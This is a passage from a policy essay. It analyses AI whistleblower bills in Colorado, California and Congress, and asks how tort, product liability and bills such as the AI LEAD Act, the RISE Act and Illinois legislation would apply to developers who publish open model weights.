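In the same months, Colorado's legislature considered a bill that contained only whistleblower rules. A Democrat, Manny Rutinel, and a Republican, Matt Soper, sponsored it in the House. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the previous year and at least $20 million on a single model. The sponsors estimated that it would apply to around ten companies, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Workers could report illegal acts, or a substantial risk to public safety even if the company had broken no law.

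Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) shows who paid lobbyists to work on the bill. Supporters were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, four labour organisations, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Opponents included TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Bankers Association, Comcast and United Airlines. Google, Amazon and Apple filed as "monitoring". No open-source group appears on either side, but the list leaves out anyone without a registered lobbyist, and small nonprofits seldom have one in Denver.

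Many of the opponents had little direct stake in the bill. Rutinel told the House Judiciary Committee that it would not affect banks. The bankers' association and Comcast filed as monitoring the bill on 14 February and switched to opposition within two weeks. They may have worried that a right to report dangers that break no law could later spread to other employers.

The Colorado bill was also harsher than California's. Workers could sue for reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages and legal fees, while the April version of SB 53 offered them only court orders and legal fees. Unlike Colorado's bill, that version also set a minimum size for the harm. The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado* (2025) reported that opponents objected less to protecting whistleblowers than to these provisions and to Colorado acting alone. One business lobbyist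 called the right to sue "a pretty punitive remedy" for such a broad bill. Governor Jared Polis's administration feared that companies would move their AI work to other states.

Some in the industry disagreed. *Written Testimony of Beth Rudden, CEO of Bast AI* describes the bill as a step towards an industry that values protecting developers as well as accountability. The committee approved it 7–3 in March, with members of both parties on each side, but the full House never voted on it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025) records it as lost on 8 May.

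### The coalition behind the federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a House version, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), a Democratic sponsor of the Senate bill.

The main author of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Republican Chuck Grassley, came to the subject through whistleblower law, which he has worked on since the 1980s, rather than through AI policy. In 2024 his office obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment contracts. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that the contracts required employees to get approval before telling federal officials anything and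 to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists them all. The table lists the main signatories alongside the supporters of the two state bills.

| Kind of group | SB 53, April 2025 | Colorado bill, spring 2025 | Federal bill, June 2025 |
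|---|---|---|---|
| AI-safety and AI-policy groups | Encode, Secure AI Project, Redwood Research and others | Encode, Secure AI Project | Encode, Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Labour organisations | None | Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado, Colorado Education Association, Teamsters Local 455 | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Whistleblower organisations | None | Psst.org (testified) | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Signals Network, Psst.org, Anti-Fraud Coalition |
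| Digital-rights and civil-liberties groups | Oakland Privacy | ACLU of Colorado | Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress |
| Open-source groups | None | None | None |

Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both work on AI safety, are the only groups in all three columns. Unions and the Signals Network were not listed as supporters of SB 53 until after April, so they may have backed it as much for its disclosure rules as for its whistleblower section.

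The federal bill had sponsors from both parties, but as of June 2026 its last recorded step was its referral to Cassidy's committee in May 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

### What it costs an open developer

Under a whistleblower law, an open developer has duties only as an employer. It has to post a notice, set up an internal channel, respond to reports and not punish the people who make them. The burden of these duties doesn't depend on how many people download the model.

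Some open developers would find a whistleblower protection law easier to accept than closed developers would. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that the AI companies had worried about employees revealing trade secrets. A company that publishes its weights has already given away its most valuable secret, though it may still want to hide its training data and methods.

Whistleblower rules also fit what defenders of open models say they want. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter from 23 organisations to the US Commerce Secretary, praises open models because regulators, researchers and journalists can examine them. Whistleblowers allow the same kind of scrutiny from inside a company, so a group that wants this scrutiny has good reason to support both open models and whistleblower protection.

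### The business objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the fullest case against SB 53's whistleblower section in a joint letter in September 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed at length. Legislators had already removed contractors and most employees from the section, but the associations still wanted it changed.

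The associations objected to special rules for one industry, saying these would set a poor precedent and cause confusion. But such rules are common in transport, and California's health care rules protect patients as well as staff. The objection would be a good argument for giving every employee the same protection, as New York did in 2021, but the associations didn't ask for that and instead defended a general law that covers only illegal acts.

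The associations also argued that existing law was enough. They cited the general rule on reporting illegal acts, section 6310 of California's Labor Code and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 6310 is about unsafe working conditions, but a model that helps someone build a weapon mostly endangers people who don't work for the company. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud at listed companies, though the associations described it as protecting reports of dangers to public health.

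The main reply is that general whistleblower law does not cover dangers that break no law. The co-sponsors of SB 53 made this point in the spring, as did John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, at the Colorado hearing, where he contrasted AI with the more heavily regulated chemical industry.

This reply was stronger in April than in September. By September the bill had disclosure rules, and any employee could report a breach of them under the general law. The associations could fairly have argued that these rules made a separate whistleblower section less necessary. They didn't, perhaps because they also opposed some of the rules.

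Their last objection was that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what counts as a risk, and they wanted a clear rule instead. New York's Labor Law uses nearly the same phrase for private employers in every industry, so courts can apply it. The governor's Working Group had also suggested borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity, where people report weaknesses even when no law may have been broken.

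The associations had a point about uncertainty, and Rosenberg's crystal ball remark is much the same complaint from the employee's side. Protecting only reports of illegal conduct, as the associations preferred, would be simpler for everyone but would not cover warnings about a release that is legal but dangerous.

The companies that the whistleblower section covered were less hostile to it than their trade associations were. The bill's co-sponsors pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for reporting concerns. Anthropic listed the whistleblower protections among the parts of the bill it supported.

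### Allies or bystanders?

AI-safety and digital-rights groups worked together on the federal bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project signed the same letter to Cassidy as the Center for Democracy and Technology and Public Knowledge. Signing a letter takes little effort, but the signatories agreed on a specific bill with strong remedies. These groups did not reach that much agreement on SB 1047.

There was less agreement in California once the bill had to pass. Gandhi defended the September cuts, saying that protecting too many people would let some of them use the law unfairly against companies. Rosenberg and the Signals Network, which had supported earlier drafts, regretted the cuts. Rosenberg said that SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California ever passed. Both objected that the law did too little, so keeping the broader version would probably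 have lost legislators business support, not digital-rights support.

The open-source groups neither backed nor opposed whistleblower protection in these cases. Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, all signed the letter to the Commerce Secretary, as did the EFF. None of them signed the letter to Cassidy or appears among the supporters or opponents of the early version of SB 53 and the Colorado bill.

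Only Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology signed both letters. Their signatures show that a group can defend both open models and AI whistleblowers, but not that Mozilla or EleutherAI would have signed the whistleblower letter if asked. Chamber of Progress, the trade group that later opposed SB 53, also signed the letter on open models, so supporting open models did not commit a group to supporting whistleblowers.

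## How would liability for harm fall on a developer who publishes model weights?

Liability rules, unlike whistleblower rules, can apply to a company's release of model weights. If someone misuses a published model, a court may have to decide how much of the damage the publisher should pay for.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a powerful model. A stranger downloads them, removes the safeguards with a few hundred dollars of extra training, and uses the model to break into the control systems of several water utilities. Pumps fail, factories and homes flood, and the damage comes to $1 billion. The police never find the attacker, so the property owners sue the company.

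### What the owners would have to prove

Their claim would fall under tort law, which makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort law applies unless a statute overrides it, and that no American statute exempts software in general. The owners could therefore sue without a special AI law.

Under negligence, an injured person would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A developer that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however great the damage. Courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly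 applies to AI developers under existing American law.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The people harmed would still have to prove that the company caused the damage, but not that it was careless.

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. One common test asks whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits. In California, once victims show that the design was a substantial factor in their injury, the seller has to prove that the benefits were greater. This test is close to negligence but puts more of the burden of proof on the seller.

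### Responsibility for a stranger's crime

Under negligence, the owners must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. American law generally imposes one on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but judges make exceptions for ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers can legally drive. But Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory holding anthrax had to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. Publishing a model falls somewhere between these cases, because most people will use it harmlessly, as they do cars, but a few copies could do as much damage as a weapon.

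A cyberattack using a published model would be fairly easy to foresee if the developer knew the model was good at hacking. Since people can remove safeguards cheaply, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised that someone did. It would have a better defence if the attacker had found a use nobody had thought of. Ramakrishnan notes that unforeseen uses are more likely with general-purpose models than with narrow ones, because people can use general-purpose models in so many ways.

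The company would also argue that the attacker, not the company, caused the damage. A later crime can sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability. But under a widely cited summary of American tort law, it doesn't if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless in the first place. If publishing the model was careless because criminals would probably use it to attack utilities, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that a criminal caused the damage. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it had a similar test for harm done by third parties.

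Some people in the industry think the publisher should never be liable. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to general models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers have no liability for misuse, but he thinks judges may often need to dismiss weak claims early so that the threat of lawsuits doesn't discourage useful releases. How far the duty extends to open models is unsettled.

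Liability also depends on the kind of damage, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If the attacker had emptied bank accounts instead of flooding buildings, many victims might have had no claim against the publisher.

A strict liability claim against the developer would probably fail. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, but have generally refused to extend it from people who use dangerous things to people who sell or distribute them. They are also reluctant to apply it to common activities, and publishing capable models is becoming more common.

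The owners' chances under product liability are harder to predict. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, although a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbots as one in 2025. Product liability also requires the company to have distributed the model commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that publishes weights for free to gain a business advantage might meet this condition, but a publisher without commercial motives almost certainly would not. The company could also argue that the attacker had changed the product. The owners would reply that the defect was there from the start, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

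Product liability can also reach other sellers and distributors of a defective product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who builds a free application on an open model. If courts extended product liability to publishers without commercial motives, it would logically cover the hobbyist too, which Ramakrishnan finds much less plausible. The same extension could expose model-hosting websites to liability.

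### Proving causation

Whichever rule applied, the owners would have to show that the attacker used this company's model. A closed developer may have records of the requests, which a court can order it to hand over. An open developer usually has none, because the attacker ran the model on his own machine. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release, since it makes it harder for victims to trace the damage to the developer.

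The owners would also have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the model. If ten similar open models were available, the company could argue that the attacker would have used another. That argument is close to the marginal-risk test that Mozilla and its allies wanted in regulation. It would give much less protection to the first company that publishes a dangerous capability.

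Under negligence, the owners would need to prove that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness. If the company had skipped a safety test, for example, they would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have held the model back or made it safer. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace how a model produced a harmful output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when proof is this difficult. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the negligence had caused it.

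### What an open licence disclaims

Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball calls these broad waivers a key part of open source's success and says they protect both independent developers and trillion-dollar companies.

The licence's waivers wouldn't help the company against the owners, who never downloaded the model or accepted its terms. They mostly protect a publisher from its own users, such as a start-up that loses money when a product it built on the model fails. They have worked well for ordinary software partly because the people it harms are usually the ones who chose to use it. When a model helps criminals attack strangers, the victims made no such choice.

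### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two companies have the same model. One publishes the weights, and the other sells access from its own servers. If neither takes precautions, there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model to do $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million.

Each company can spend $1 million to filter dangerous material out of its training data, which lowers the risk to 0.8%. Only the closed company can monitor its users, which costs another $3 million and lowers the risk to 0.2%. Each precaution prevents more expected harm than it costs. If both companies take every precaution available to them, the expected harm is $8 million for the open model and $2 million for the closed one.

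The table shows what each company would spend and expect to pay. It assumes for now that courts can always tell which model the attacker used, correctly judge whether a company was careful, and hold careless companies liable for the full damage.

| Rule | Open company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court accepts that publishing was reasonable | $1m on precautions, no damages | $4m on precautions, no damages |
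| Negligence, if the court finds publishing itself careless | $1m on precautions, $8m in expected damages | $4m on precautions, no damages |
| Strict liability | $1m on precautions, $8m in expected damages | $4m on precautions, $2m in expected damages |
| Product liability, if removable safeguards count as a defect | $1m on precautions, $8m in expected damages | $4m on precautions, no damages |
| Product liability, if the open release was not commercial | Nothing | $4m on precautions, no damages |

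Negligence could therefore be the cheapest rule for an open developer or one of the most expensive. If courts consider only the precautions available to a developer that publishes its weights, the open company spends less than the closed one and victims bear the remaining $8 million of expected harm. If courts also count keeping the weights private as a precaution, the company must justify publishing them. Closed access would have cost $3 million in monitoring and prevented $6 million of expected harm, a net saving of $3 million, so publishing would be reasonable only if its benefits to the public were worth more than that.

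Ball saw this danger in SB 1047. The bill required developers to take reasonable care over versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned, and he feared this would amount to strict liability, especially for open models. The second and third rows of the table show how that could happen, since the open company pays $9 million in both. But courts would first have to find that publishing the weights was careless, and the bill didn't require them to.

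The results change when proof is uncertain. Suppose the victims can identify a closed model 90% of the time but an open one only 30% of the time. Under strict liability, the closed company would still take both precautions and expect to spend $5.8 million in all. The open company would do better to skip the filtering, which would cost $1 million and save only $600,000 in expected damages. It would then expect to pay $3 million, about half as much as the closed company, although its model would be five times as likely to cause the disaster.

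Negligence has a similar weakness. Filtering would prevent only two disasters in ten. If the open company didn't filter and a disaster followed, the victims couldn't show that filtering would probably have prevented it, so they would lose under the ordinary rules of proof. The company would have no financial reason to take its only available precaution unless courts relaxed those rules.

Small companies are a further problem, because nobody can collect $1 billion from a company worth $200 million. Under strict liability, such a company wouldn't spend the $1 million on filtering, which would save it only $400,000 because the most it can lose is $200 million. Under negligence, it would filter if courts relaxed the rules on causation, because filtering could protect it from the whole claim and remove an expected loss of $2 million. Ramakrishnan uses this argument to defend negligence for harms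 that could bankrupt even the richest developers.

### Does a neutral rule penalise openness?

If victims could trace every attack, a strict liability law with the same wording for both companies could cost the open one $9 million and the closed one $6 million. The closed company can also raise its prices to cover its costs, while the open one earns nothing from each download. Insurance could widen the gap. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance, and the richest could cover their own losses while new competitors could not.

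Defenders of strict liability can answer that the extra $3 million reflects the greater damage the open model is expected to do. Its publisher is also better placed than the flooded factory owners to decide whether releasing it is worthwhile. If the publisher were not liable, the owners would in effect subsidise open models without having agreed to it.

I think this answer is right about the harm but leaves out the benefits. If researchers, start-ups and schools gain $20 million from the open model, publishing it is well worth the extra risk. The developer receives little of that gain but would have to pay for all the damage, so it might keep the weights private. Closed developers also create benefits they can't charge for, but an open developer gives away more of its model's value.

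Weil has proposed subsidies for AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could administer them precisely enough, because a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking particular useful answers that might lead to lawsuits. His objection is weaker for the choice between open and closed release, which a company makes once per model and a grant could reward directly. Officials would still have to estimate the value of an open release, and open developers might reasonably worry about depending on government money.

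A company also has options between publishing the weights and withholding them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that dividing AI into "open" and "closed" is a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open-source software. Before publishing the weights, a company could give them to vetted researchers or let utilities use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. A court deciding whether the release was reasonable could ask why the company hadn't taken these steps.

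### The scholarly case for stricter rules

Weil argues that negligence law misses the most important decision, which is whether to undertake an activity at all. In his view, courts ask only whether a company took proper precautions in carrying it out. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a model from behaving dangerously, the company skipped no known precaution, and the victims get no compensation.

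Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find a company negligent for putting a product on the market at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good reply to Weil, but it should worry open developers, because by the same reasoning courts can treat publishing model weights as careless.

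He also objects that strict liability would make developers pay for misuse of harmless abilities, for example if a model taught someone to code and that person later stole from a digital wallet. Limiting it to abnormally dangerous abilities would mean distinguishing, say, finding flaws in simple code from finding them in complex code, and he thinks courts would have to do that by weighing risks and benefits, as they do under negligence. Finally, he expects that once dangerous models are common, publishing a strong one may sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

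Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability because it focuses on defects in the product rather than on AI companies' practices, which are often hard to see. She expects it to encourage safer design from the outset. Product liability suits chatbots sold to the public better than open weights, since it may not cover non-commercial releases.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, has made the fullest case against special treatment for open developers. *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's good intentions did not affect liability, and legislatures later created only limited protections. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* applies this reasoning to models and argues that immunity for open source rests on a discredited theory that charities need not pay for the harm they do.

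The comparison also suggests a compromise. A 1996 US law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intentionally cause harm. A similar rule for models would protect a university that made an ordinary mistake, but not a company that knew its model could help attack utilities and published it without testing. This protection is harder to justify for companies that publish weights mainly to weaken their rivals, since their motives aren't charitable.

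Even defenders of liability see a conflict between liability and disclosure. A company that looks for dangers and records them creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, and may face punitive damages because it knew of the dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on liability alone is perverse in some ways, and that regulators or neutral experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

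Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that gives AI companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Depending on the conditions, open developers could qualify for this immunity as easily as closed ones, because they can test and document a model before they release it. But the flooded factory owners would then have no claim against the publisher, so lawmakers would have to find another way to compensate them.

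### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. The directive counts it as one, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and counts the developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to the recitals reproduced by Lexaris, a legislation monitoring site. "Mere source code" counts as information, not a product. The recitals do not make clear whether model weights are more like source code or working software. A court would probably treat them as software, because people can run them with standard tools.

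Free and open-source software is exempt from the EU Product Liability Directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The exemption was meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the original proposal. A university that posts a model for other researchers should be exempt. A company can be acting commercially even if it charges no money, because supplying software in exchange for users' personal data sometimes counts, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

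The exemption also requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the software. Models released with restrictions on who can use them, or for what, might not qualify. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, victims can sue that company but not the volunteer who wrote the software. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, so an "as is" clause would not protect a commercial publisher.

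Only individuals can claim under the directive, according to Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*. In the example, residents of the flooded homes could sue a commercial publisher, but the companies that owned the factories would have to rely on national law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The evidence rules would probably have helped victims of closed models more, since a developer who publishes model weights has no records of the attack to disclose.

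### California's AB 316

California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes.

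Under California's AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allowed. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company that Ng founded, overstated the law by reporting that AB 316 makes developers liable for what their autonomous systems do.

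AB 316 would not change liability for the attack on the water utilities, because a person directed it. If the stranger had instead run the modified model as an agent and it had damaged the pumps without instructions, neither the stranger nor the publisher could blame the AI. The publisher could still argue that the stranger's changes caused the damage, and the owners would have to prove that publishing the weights was careless.

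## Do the critics accept liability in place of licensing?

Liability after harm should appeal to people who dislike licensing, because a developer can publish a model without permission and pays only if something goes wrong. The signatories of the July 2026 open letter on open weights wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which seems close to tort law. But in 2024 the EFF, the AI Alliance and the group around Mozilla all objected to holding developers liable for what users do.

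The critics' response depends largely on who would be liable. Legislators can leave existing law to deal with the person who misuses a model, or they can make deployers liable, meaning the people and businesses that put a model to use. They can also hold developers liable for their own negligence or for downstream misuse, even by strangers. The critics have attacked developer liability for downstream misuse hardest and said much less about the other options.

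### Who should pay, according to the critics

Hardly anyone objects to suing or prosecuting the person who misuses a model, but there is a dispute about whether developers should be liable too. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), the White House's March 2026 policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. Taken literally, this would protect even careless developers. The owners of the flooded factories, for example, would probably have nobody to sue if the police never found the attacker.

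Trade associations often want whoever changed or deployed the model to be liable. In its letter on New York's bill, CCIA compared that person to a mechanic who modifies an engine. An engine maker is still liable for an engine that was defective when it left the factory, so the comparison is consistent with making developers liable for their own mistakes, although CCIA didn't mention this.

Mozilla has given liability the most thought. Mozilla's Mark Surman, in his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, described a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice after a medical company fine-tunes another company's model. He wrote that the question was not only where harm originates but "who can best mitigate it", according to Search Engine Journal. By that test, the medical company would usually be liable for the advice, and the original developer for faults only it could have found.

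Two years later Mozilla (2025) published a report on liability that it had commissioned from Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris. She says the number of companies involved makes it hard to identify the mistake or mistakes behind an accident (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Mozilla doesn't necessarily share the report's conclusions, but a group that rejected all liability would have had little reason to commission it.

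Mozilla also accepts that original developers have duties to the people downstream. During the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* listed duties on developers of foundation models among the points that "should not be up for negotiation". In *Openness and AI*, Mozilla asked legislators to fit such duties to what open-source communities can do. Both documents are about regulation, so they are only indirect evidence of Mozilla's views on compensation.

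The Center for Democracy and Technology may have gone further. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over faulty AI. According to AI Standard of Care, an unsigned website and a weak source, the Center then worried that victims lacked adequate legal recourse. If that's right, the Center has defended open models and also wanted to help victims sue.

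The EFF's position on liability is less clear. It has long defended Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so it would probably also resist making publishers of models responsible for what their users do. In its *Oppose letter on A.B. 412* (2026), the EFF objected that an exemption in California's copyright disclosure bill covered universities and governments but left out open-source experimentation and "independent developers tweaking existing models". It would probably want a liability law to exempt such developers and experimentation too. On this subject, Hugging Face and EleutherAI are still best known for the letter they signed with Mozilla in 2024.

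These groups have therefore accepted that developers should bear some responsibility, but none of them proposes replacing licensing with liability in these statements. The recent liability bills show that much would depend on the details.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. They were concerned about chatbots harming children. Three parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots testified at a hearing where Durbin previewed the bill.

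The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable, even if it had been careful, for a system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

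The bill has no exemption for open models and no compute or revenue threshold, so a student who codes a small model and posts it for others to use would count as a developer. Ordinary product liability covers only commercial sellers, but this bill would apply to anyone who distributes a system, apparently even for free.

Several clauses would burden open developers more than closed ones, probably by accident. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated it. Open licences authorise nearly every change, and every developer knows that people strip safeguards from open models, so an open developer could almost never use this defence. For the same reason, someone who strips the safeguards might not count as having substantially modified the model, though they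 would still be liable for intentional misuse.

The bill would also forbid developers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability in contracts or terms and conditions. The "as is" clauses in standard open licences limit liability in roughly this way. A court might find them reasonable in a free licence, but if it didn't, publishing under the MIT licence could break the law. CCIA had warned New York's legislators that open-source developers "cannot function" without such clauses, which go back at least to the first GNU General Public License. This bill's restriction also covers liability under state law, unlike the one in New York's early bill.

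Liability could also fall on users of open models, because a deployer can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts. A start-up that builds on a model from a volunteer project or a Chinese laboratory might have to pay for the developer's mistakes, which it would not have to do if it bought access from a rich American company. The start-up could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would already know that the developer couldn't or wouldn't pay.

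Foreign developers would have to name an agent living in the United States before making a system available there. Black Forest Labs could do that easily, but a student in Berlin who uploads a model probably wouldn't know about the rule, and the Attorney General could seek an order against her. The law would also apply to conduct from before it took effect if the victim sued afterward, so it would cover models that developers published years ago and can't recall.

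The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve endorsers. Most are child-safety groups, lawyers for victims or campaigners against large technology companies. The list also includes Encode and one AI company, Bria AI, but no open-source group and none of the digital-rights groups that wrote about SB 1047. Encode's Adam Billen said the bill would avoid repeating the mistake of Section 230, a law that the EFF regards as a protection for free speech.

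According to a US Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular steps for developing a system, which is the main attraction of liability for people who dislike licensing. But a small open developer might prefer a fixed list of steps to the risk of a lawsuit it can't afford to defend. BillTrack50 (2025) lists five sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced and sent to committee on the same day. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

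### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a very different bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error.

To qualify for immunity under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a developer must publish a model card describing the training data, tests and known limits. It must also publish the model specification, which includes the system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before a user's request) and the guidance given to people who rated its answers in training. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must update the documents within 30 days of releasing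 a new version or discovering a serious new failure, or it loses protection for harm that the delay causes. The immunity never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Suppose a doctor relies on an open model that misreads a scan. If the publisher has met the conditions, the patient can sue the doctor but not the publisher. If the hospital's engineers fine-tuned the model, the hospital is also a developer, and it is immune from liability for errors in its version only if it has its own documents.

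The bill doesn't mention open models, but most of its conditions suit them. A developer can post the documents with the weights and doesn't have to control anyone. Volunteers might still struggle, because their model card must be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", who could include OpenAI, and they must keep it up to date. A project that trained on someone else's collection of ratings may never have seen the instructions given to the raters.

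The RISE Act would also do nothing about the open-source groups' main fear, because it covers errors in professional work and not crimes by strangers. It would give no added protection to the publisher of a model used in a cyberattack.

Lummis denies that the bill gives AI blanket immunity. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill makes licensed professionals ultimately responsible for their advice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar argument against federal immunity in general, comparing it to Section 230. The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's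 *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and its planned start date of 1 December 2025 has passed.

### Illinois

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered bills to limit developers' liability and bills to extend it. According to Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 was an initiative of OpenAI. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harm" unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. It defines critical harm much as the RAISE Act first did, with the same minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

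In return, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until release and publish a transparency report with the model. A developer that already has a similar protocol can instead accept the EU's code of practice or let a federal agency test its models. In August 2025 Chris Lehane of OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat those two alternatives as compliance with California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that added immunity.

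The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* accommodates open weights. A developer must describe how it will monitor a model only to the extent that it deploys the model itself, and must describe how it secures the weights only for the period before release. But the bill's protection from liability applies only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not cover EleutherAI or someone who fine-tuned a frontier model. A developer could also be immune after a disaster that injured 100 people but not after one that injured 99, because the bill doesn't cover smaller disasters. It also doesn't cover crimes that a person directs, such as the attack on the water utilities.

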